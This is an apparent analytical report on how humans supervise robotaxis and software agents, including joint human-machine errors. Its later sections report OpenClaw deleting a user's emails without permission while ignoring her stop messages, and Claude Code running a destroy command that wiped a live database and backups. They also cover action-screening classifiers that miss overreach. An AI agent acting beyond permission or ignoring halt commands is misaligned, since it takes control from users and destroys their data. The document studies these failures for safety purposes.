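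An empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Events then followed in this order:

1. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
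5. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
6. The car behind the Waymo car also passed the bus.

Nobody was hit. The NTSB's account leaves out what the assistant saw, how long the reply took and why it was wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The licence seems an unlikely explanation, since the concern about licences is about Waymo's overseas staff and this assistant was in Michigan. Network delay alone also seems unlikely, because it lasts a fraction of a second and a bus takes much longer to load. An old image is more plausible, because "No" could have been the right answer if the car sent one from before the bus put out its stop arms. A still image might also have caught the lights between flashes, though it should have shown the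 stop arms.

The preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

### Whether the Austin case was a joint error

The car may well have remained safely stopped if the assistant had not replied. It had stopped without help, stayed there while four other vehicles drove past, and moved only after the reply, which suggests that the reply prompted it to move. But Waymo cars had previously stopped for school buses and then driven on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in one of the earlier Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and set off again while a student was crossing the street. Waymo's cars also usually resolve their own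 questions, so the software might have reached the same wrong answer a few seconds later. In that case, the assistant only failed to prevent the error.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, but this is only weak evidence that a better view would not have helped, because nobody had asked those drivers whether the signals were on. Some may have seen the stop arms and ignored them, and others may not have been paying attention. Neither explains why the remote assistant, whose whole task was to look at the bus, got the answer wrong. The driver behind the Waymo car may have just followed it. The NTSB counted the vehicles that passed but not those that waited, so its count doesn't show what most drivers would have done.

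Anyone standing on the pavement would almost certainly have answered yes to the same question, so the Austin case was probably a joint error. Most of the remaining doubt is about the software.

### Software faults and assistants' faults

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can force recalls, began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

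By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to stop operating when students were usually travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply. Koopman says that Waymo refused, and notes that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

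Waymo chose to change its software. The recall covered versions released from 20 August 2025 until a new one came out on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The company finished updating the cars on 17 November and notified NHTSA of the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after the update. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added that incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

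On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, but that the total number is hidden.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected. Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta have depended on chance witnesses.

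The recall dealt with a software defect that could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. A wrong answer from an assistant can cause the same behaviour, so investigators need Waymo's logs to tell which was responsible, because video from the bus won't show it. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, but nobody has published how many involved an assistant.

A software update may not reduce wrong answers from remote assistants. It could even lead to more of them if the new version made cars stop and ask about buses that the old version would have driven past. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it would be worth checking before concluding that the update failed.

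The trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) before the NTSB had determined a cause. The NTSB had reported a remote assistant's wrong answer, but it was still investigating the software that acted on that answer.

### What the car can check

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. Motional wrote that its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant suggests. May Mobility wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo wrote to Markey that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this with every software release. It pointed to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

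The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that the car in Austin had followed bad guidance. This is a good objection to the broad claim that the cars ignore dangerous advice, but it doesn't show that the narrower check on suggested paths failed, because the assistant in Austin had answered a factual question rather than suggested a path.

A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but it has much less data for checking an answer about a bus's signals, since it may have requested help because it couldn't determine whether they were active. Nothing was blocking the car's lane on East Oltorf Street, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stay stopped. The only reason was the bus's signals, which the assistant had just reported as inactive.

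The software may have made its own estimate of whether the signals were on, since Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed without it. Discarding good evidence of an active school bus after a one-word reply would be a serious design fault, but if the software had almost no evidence either way, it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Waymo's main public statements came before Markey's objection and don't answer it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats that the system can use or reject what an assistant tells it. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

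Koopman disagrees, citing a rough calculation that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers. To check either claim, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed. The raw count from East Oltorf Street, where five human drivers and one Waymo car broke the law, would be misleading because it leaves out the number of encounters.

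### A red light and a power cut in San Francisco

An earlier Waymo case resembles the one in Austin. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car. The vehicles did not touch, and no injuries were reported.

This was probably a joint error too. A car waiting at a red light is usually safe, and a driver at the junction would normally have seen the light. The case may be stronger evidence against the claimed machine veto than the school bus case, because Waymo's software has to recognise traffic lights constantly. But the public accounts don't show whether the software had recognised this light before the assistant's command arrived.

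In December 2025, Waymo's system failed because requests reached its remote assistants faster than they could respond, although no one gave a wrong answer. A power cut had turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the first day. At some junctions, though, the software requested confirmation from an assistant before going, and some cars stood in the road long enough to make the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended its service.

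The company said it introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. They work when an occasional traffic signal goes dark, but a power cut can cause every car in the area to send one at the same time.

If the software could have crossed safely without asking, these delays were joint errors, even if the assistants answered every question correctly. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that the software often could have done so, but Waymo hasn't shown that this was true at the junctions where cars asked for confirmation, which may have been harder.

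### Staffing, licences and the missing intervention rate

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously, which makes the ratio less alarming. They answer a request and then return to a common pool.

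Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a local driver's licence but not an American one. At the other companies, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every assistant has a US licence except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. The office calls Waymo's policy an unprecedented safety risk, because a foreign driving test doesn't cover American road rules.

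Such a test may leave out, for example, the American rule on school buses, since few countries have one like it. Specific training could cover the gap, however, and a licence alone is weak protection, since the one assistant known to have answered wrongly about a school bus worked in Michigan. Waymo also reserves its more complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a specialised team based entirely in the United States.

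Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. There is no public data on whether longer shifts lead to more wrong answers. But a night spent waiting for help requests from trucks could strain attention as much as watching a display on which little happens, as Bainbridge described.

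The companies also described what they do after an assistant makes a mistake. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation, counsels the assistant and, if the problem continues or is severe enough, dismisses them. Aurora also reviews the assistant's tools and may change them. Aurora's approach is more likely to prevent a joint error from recurring, because a misleading screen that isn't fixed can cause the next assistant to make the same mistake.

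Waymo and May Mobility explained why they, like the other five companies, would not disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo said the number of requests was not material to judging its system, because most lapse before anyone answers. May Mobility said its figures weren't comparable with other companies' and could be misleading. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by number of requests, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions ended with the assistant changing the vehicle's plan. Waymo's objection doesn't apply to that figure, because it excludes requests that lapsed.

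Motional disclosed slightly more than the others. About 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 about 6 percent did. The drop shows that the software had improved at this task, but it doesn't show whether the cars needed less help overall. Motional also told Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

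Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. His planned legislation would set rules on assistants' location and qualifications, network delay, and what companies must report.

### When advice is not enough

Sometimes a person has to move a stuck robotaxi. In March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn in Austin stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which people plead with the car to move. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage.

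Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. The car was already blocking the road without anyone's advice, so this was a failed rescue rather than a joint error. A person in the driving seat solved the problem quickly once the software allowed manual driving.

Waymo's tool for moving stuck cars is meant for a car stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained assistant can make the car creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

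Tesla gives its remote staff more control for this kind of situation. It told Markey that remote driving lets the company promptly move a car from a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. The ambulance incident in Austin shows why that might be useful, but it is less clear that a remote driver relying only on cameras could safely have turned a car around in the dark among frightened people.

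### Tesla's remote driving crashes

Tesla kept the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports confidential for almost a year. When it released them in May 2026, they showed that remote drivers had been in control in two of the crashes. A third such crash followed soon afterwards. The details below come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
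|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after turning left and mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The fence crash is the clearest joint error of the three. The car would not go forward, so on its own it would probably have stayed where it was. A driver with a normal view would have been very unlikely to drive over a kerb and into a fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor, but no passengers, was on board in both of the Austin crashes. The monitor had a better view than the remote driver, and Tesla's descriptions don't explain why the monitor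 didn't drive the car or stop it in time.

The barricade crash probably also passes both tests, though the public description is very short. The tree stump case is less certain. A driver in the car might have stayed off the grass, but once on it, they could also have missed a hidden stump.

None of the objects was moving, so the scene did not change while the remote driver decided what to do. Under the same conditions, the operators at MIT had coped by moving a little and waiting. Delay could still have contributed to the fence and barricade crashes, because a car at 8 mph covers 3.6 metres in a second. A poor view of the ground seems a better explanation for the Houston crash. That car was moving at 2 mph, which is less than one metre per second, and delay had made no significant difference when Neumeier's drivers parked at a slightly higher speed.

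*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that analyses NHTSA's crash data, reports five such crashes by late November 2026. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue when the remote driver took over. The fifth crash report gave no reason for the takeover.

The fields in a crash report can also hide a remote driver. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the field for who was driving, so only the written description revealed one. This fits Electrek's finding that the Houston crash was the first that Tesla had labelled as remotely driven. In all five, Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged, so a researcher who relied on that entry would blame the software for crashes that happened while a person was driving.

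### Why nobody can calculate the risk

Crash reports, like aviation's accident files, leave out the interventions that went well. This is why, as Electrek notes, every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision.

Tesla hasn't published how many times its remote drivers took control. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would mean that one recovery in ten went wrong, while five in 5,000 would mean one in a thousand. Those rates would justify very different decisions about whether to continue.

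The data do allow a rough comparison per mile. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in Tesla's driverless fleet over nearly two million miles up to September 2026, and three of the five remote driving crashes date from after driverless operation began. Suppose that all three are among the 24. The other 21 work out at one crash for about every 95,000 miles. To match that rate, remote drivers would have had to cover about 286,000 miles:

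3 crashes × 95,000 miles per crash ≈ 286,000 miles

Covering that distance at Tesla's 10 mph limit would take at least 28,600 hours, the equivalent of almost five people driving day and night from late January to the end of September. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, so the crash rate per mile for remote driving must be far higher than for the software.

This doesn't prove that Tesla should stop using remote drivers. They take over where the software has failed, and driving a few metres out of a dead end may be harder than driving a mile on an ordinary street. Remote driving should be compared with the alternatives, such as leaving the car where it is until an employee reaches it, which could be safe on a quiet residential road but dangerous on a busy one. To make that comparison, Tesla would need to record where each car was stuck and estimate what would have happened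 if it had stayed there.

The three crashes in the table did little harm because the cars were moving slowly, which suggests that Tesla's speed limit is working. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car hitting a fence at 35 mph would carry about 19 times as much energy as one at 8 mph. But minor damage is poor evidence that the remote drivers performed well. They drove into stationary objects, and someone who fails to see a barricade might also fail to see a child crouching beside it, whom a car could badly injure even at 8 mph.

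Minor crashes are also useful warnings because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Air Force investigators could learn from a drone lost over a desert for the same reason. To learn from minor crashes, a company has to treat a scraped bumper as evidence about how the car and its remote assistants work together, and not only as a small repair bill.

### How advice and remote driving go wrong

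The known cases are too few to show which arrangement is safer, but they do suggest that the two tend to fail differently.

| | Advice | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mistake | A false fact or a wrong permission | A wrong movement |
| What happens next | The software carries it out, possibly at normal traffic speed | The person carries it out, at 10 mph or less at Tesla |
| What might stop it | A check for obstacles, which may miss a broken traffic rule | The person noticing in time on a delayed and partial view |
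| How outsiders find out | From witnesses, cameras or investigators, unless there is a crash | From crash reports, even when the damage is slight |

A remote assistant's advice can look safer than it is because the software carries it out so well. The Waymo car in Austin presumably passed the bus smoothly and in its own lane, so better steering would not have helped. A remote driver's mistake is more obvious because the car mounts a kerb or hits something.

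Koopman's test classifies remote work by whether a wrong decision can hurt somebody. Waymo's assistants sometimes check whether a car is clean, and a mistake there means an unhappy passenger. Others suggest a path around an obstacle or report on a school bus's signals. All of this is officially remote assistance, but by Koopman's test the question about the school bus belongs with Tesla's remote driving. A company that applied the test would train and supervise people according to the harm their mistakes could cause, whether or not they drove the cars remotely.

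The last row of the table affects any comparison between companies. Motorhead found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox, described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. This is expected for Waymo, which says it doesn't use remote drivers, and it doesn't show how often an assistant's advice was wrong. The Austin incident, which was not a crash, became public because it happened in front of a bus with cameras, in a school district that was already looking for Waymo cars. A wrong answer at an ordinary junction, with no one filming, would probably have stayed in the company's logs.

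## How people intervene in software agents, 2025 and 2026

Failures of software agents are easier to study than those of robotaxis, because users often describe them in public and some companies publish statistics on how people supervise their agents. Most of this evidence is about coding agents, and much of it is about Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work.

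### What an agent learns from each intervention

Claude Code pauses when it needs permission or has a question, and it can wait indefinitely for a reply, according to Anthropic's developer guide. People can also interrupt it or send it a correction while it is working. The information the agent receives depends on how they intervene.

| What the person does | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| Approves a step | The result of the step |
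| Changes a step, then approves it | The result of the changed step |
| Rejects a step | A refusal, with the person's reason |
| Answers a question | The option they chose or the words they typed |
| Interrupts | A signal to stop, sometimes with a new instruction |
| Corrects the agent during its work | A message, which may have to wait for current actions to finish |
| Takes over, then hands back | Whatever the person reports or the software detects |

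The agent receives the same approval whether the person studied the command for ten minutes or pressed a key without reading it. The person can also save an approval so that matching steps run without a prompt, which means one quick decision may authorise many later actions.

When a person changes an agent's proposed step before approving it, the agent may not know what was actually run. HexDocs' *User Input*, an adaptation of the guide for Elixir, notes that Claude sees the result but "is not told you changed anything". For example, if an agent asks to delete two folders and the person removes one from the command, the agent may carry on as if both were gone unless the output makes the change obvious. The same can happen when someone edits a file by hand and then lets the agent continue.

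When Claude Code generates a question for the user, it also generates two to four possible answers. Developers can add a box for other replies. Without one, the user can only choose from those answers, like the delivery robot's assistant with her two buttons.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but they saw only single actions, nearly a million of them, from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

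Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking permission, about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

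Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise agents without supervising less. They let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so they may be using their attention where it matters most. The company therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see a decline in human oversight. They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill and awareness to agents, and add that users approve one prompt after another until they stop reading them. They also say that developers could create a feedback loop if they treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, because a tired reviewer's quick "yes" would then reward outputs that are easy to skim.

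They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. The difference is real, but much of their evidence for lost skill comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Their account of how supervision could weaken is plausible, but they don't measure how much it has weakened among people who use agents.

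Anthropic's evidence for better supervision is also indirect, because people interrupt for many reasons. In its sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the person already had enough help to continue alone. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, which weakens the comparison.

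The total number of interventions may even fall as people switch to auto-approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. At that rate, a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. A user who rejects the other 7 percent would step in about as often even if only one action in eight needed permission. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it shows that a rising interruption rate need not mean more intervention overall.

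The 93 percent approval rate could reflect either fatigue or good judgement. Anthropic mentions it while describing approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. To replace most of the prompts, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions. To tell fatigue from good judgement, researchers would need to know how many of the approved actions a careful person would have refused.

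Classifiers are already changing how people supervise agents. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats in this mode. In Anthropic's version, a blocked agent first looks for a safer way to continue, and the software alerts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The user's job then resembles a robotaxi assistant's, because they hear from the agent only when it has a problem and may not have followed what it did before.

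The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The delivery robot's software made the same kind of error when it applied a "Yes" about a plastic sheet to everything near the crossing.

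### Confident reviewers who missed defects

Researchers have to plant errors and see who finds them, because usage logs don't show what reviewers overlooked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

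Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply skipped checking. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
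| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest loss came at the second stage, because many checks had little to do with what could go wrong. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, since the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise its meaning. The drone crew in the Seychelles likewise saw the engine failure without realising that they had caused it.

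Programming skill helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that regular users develop good instincts for when to step in, although the study was too small to rule it out. The results also strengthen the concern about lost skills, because knowledge of the work itself helped people find errors.

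Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had done. So people can adapt when they get feedback. At work, though, a programmer may not learn about a silent defect for months.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

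The laboratory conditions could have affected the results in either direction. Four of the six tasks had faulty code, far more than most users would tolerate, which should have made participants suspicious. But nothing depended on their work, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Some defects were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall figure of 39 percent is a poor guide to real projects.

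In these cases, the agent had already written the faulty code and the reviewer failed to catch it, so they didn't cause the error jointly. The study therefore shows that a person's approval is a weak safeguard against a plausible mistake, but not that the approval made anything worse.

### The inbox that kept emptying

OpenClaw is an open-source software agent that people can control through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, asked it to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she gave permission. It began deleting emails anyway, and her messages telling it to stop had no effect.

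Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it there.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary because the whole conversation is too long for the language model to take in at once. Her large inbox triggered this process, and she said the summary had lost her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. She had come to trust it, but she had never tested what would happen to the instruction in a long conversation.

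The account comes mainly from Yue's own posts. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* states that the outlet could not independently verify what happened. The explanation for the missing instruction is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

The evidence strongly suggests that Yue's messages failed because OpenClaw treated her orders as ordinary conversation, and that the phone had nothing to do with it. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue the software recognised a plain "stop" as a command. The software matched only exact phrases, and her messages contained other words. In a test version released within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run.

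OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes two settings that hold ordinary messages sent during a run until the run ends. Yue's agent was probably using one of these, in which case it would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" after it had finished deleting. OpenClaw now tries to pass such messages to the agent while it works, but with one type of agent, according to OpenClaw's documentation, they arrive only after the current actions have finished.

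This was a failed rescue as well, since the agent was already deleting emails when Yue stepped in. The lost instruction had also caused mode confusion. Yue believed the agent could only make suggestions, while it was working as if it had permission to act. A rule in the email software that blocked deletion would still have applied after the agent lost the instruction.

### The database deleted with its owner's help

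On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data courses. The site's founder, Grigorev, had stepped in to correct an earlier mistake within about an hour before the deletion, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a list of the equipment it manages in a state file.

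1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one.
2. Claude Code ran Terraform, which found no list and started to create everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed that the agent was creating far too much, and stopped it.
4. He told it to find the duplicates and delete only those.
5. While it was doing this, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of equipment.
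6. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
7. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items separately. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the rest of the platform and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. One table held more than 1.9 million rows of course data.

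This is the clearest joint error among the software cases. Grigorev's first intervention was correct and limited the damage to some unwanted duplicates. The old file, which he supplied to help the agent, changed what the destroy command would delete. Without it, the command would probably have removed only those duplicates, because the newer file listed nothing else. A person who had loaded the old file themselves would have been much more likely to realise that the command would now delete the live site.

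Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. By itself, that mistake only created duplicates. The deletion also required the handover of the old file and an agent that could act without asking permission. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with Grigorev, lists the agent's skip-permissions mode among the causes.

This error closely resembles the one during the console switch at Nogales, when a lever still set for camera work cut off the fuel. Here, the system used a list left over from the old computer as a list of things to delete. In both cases, the system treated a record of an earlier situation as what the person wanted now.

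Grigorev took the blame and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs it himself. He also added deletion protection and backups that Terraform can't remove. These safeguards are probably more reliable than his reviews, since they would still work if he approved a bad plan. The agent had earlier given him the good advice to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he rejected it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

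### Which mechanisms carry over from vehicles

The mechanisms behind joint errors in vehicles carry over to software to different degrees, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| Mechanism | How it appears in software agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old information | An approval or a file no longer matches the current situation | One documented case, otherwise analogy |
| Lost awareness | Reviewers miss defects and feel confident | Measured in a laboratory, but without a comparison group |
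| State mismatch at handover | The person and the agent disagree about which rules or files apply | Two cases, each known mainly from the user's account |
| Overload | Agents produce more than people can read | Amount of output measured, resulting errors not |
| Overshooting after delayed corrections | No clear example | Analogy, probably a weak one |

Files may change while a coding agent waits for a person's approval, so the person may approve an action based on old information unless the software ties the approval to a saved state. How often this happens is unknown. Unlike a remotely driven vehicle, a coding agent doesn't need continuous steering, so a slow reply is unlikely to make it swing back and forth like the delayed robot arm.

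On lost awareness, Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often reviewers missed defects, but not whether using an agent caused them to miss those defects. No participant wrote the same code unaided, so the study lacks the kind of comparison that Endsley and Kiris made. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that coding agents put programmers out of the loop rests partly on analogy with older automation.

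State mismatch carries over most directly from vehicles to software agents. Agents may be even more prone to it, because the rules they follow can be part of a conversation that the software later shortens. A lever stays where someone left it and anyone can check its position, but Yue had no similar way to see that her instruction was gone.

Even a single coding agent can overload a person with too much to read, whereas a robotaxi assistant is overloaded by too many vehicles. The June 2026 study by Anthropic found that Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes ten minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. The median turn in the earlier study lasted about 45 seconds. By the fan-out formula, a person who read everything could look after 0.75 / 10 + 1, or about 1.1 agents. The calculation mixes an average with a median, and much of the output may not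 need reading. But it explains why people rely on summaries and test results, and relying on them is how the participants with silent defects went wrong.

In the same study, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. This division of labour is sensible as long as the dangerous decisions are about what to do. Grigorev rightly decided to delete the duplicates, but the agent made the dangerous decision, which was how to delete them.

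### Pausing, undoing and acting quickly

A coding agent can usually wait days for advice without harming anyone, whereas a car that stops to wait may block an ambulance. Claude Code can save its session, shut down and resume when the reply comes. Pausing is less safe during some jobs, such as moving a live database, because stopping halfway can leave the system unusable.

A pause also has to take effect before the damage is done. An agent that acts once every five seconds, roughly the pace that Anthropic's figures imply, would take 36 actions in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. The effect of 36 commands is much harder to estimate than the distance a car travels during a delay, because one command can delete a single email or thousands.

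The other advantage is that mistakes can often be undone, since most agent actions seem reversible. Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would include nearly one on average. They probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so some agents may take them often and others hardly ever. An action may also be reversible only in principle. Grigorev recovered his data because Amazon had a copy that he didn't know about.

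Restoring an earlier state often doesn't solve the problem, even when it is possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it. Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't unsend an email, and an agent that has forgotten making a payment may make it again.

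The same analysis suggests that people would often need to step in much earlier than they do, because by the time something looks wrong, later work has usually built on the error. The first error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, but the agents usually ignored it. These results come from Claude's reading of records from failed runs on research tasks, so they can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

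Saved states could make joint errors easier to investigate. An investigator could restore the files and the conversation, remove the person's reply and let the agent continue in a sealed copy of the system. Because agents don't always make the same choice twice, the investigator would have to repeat this many times and compare how often the runs ended badly with and without the reply. In Grigorev's case, the investigator would rerun the cleanup many times without the old state file and count how often the live database survived.

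## When an agent should ask for help

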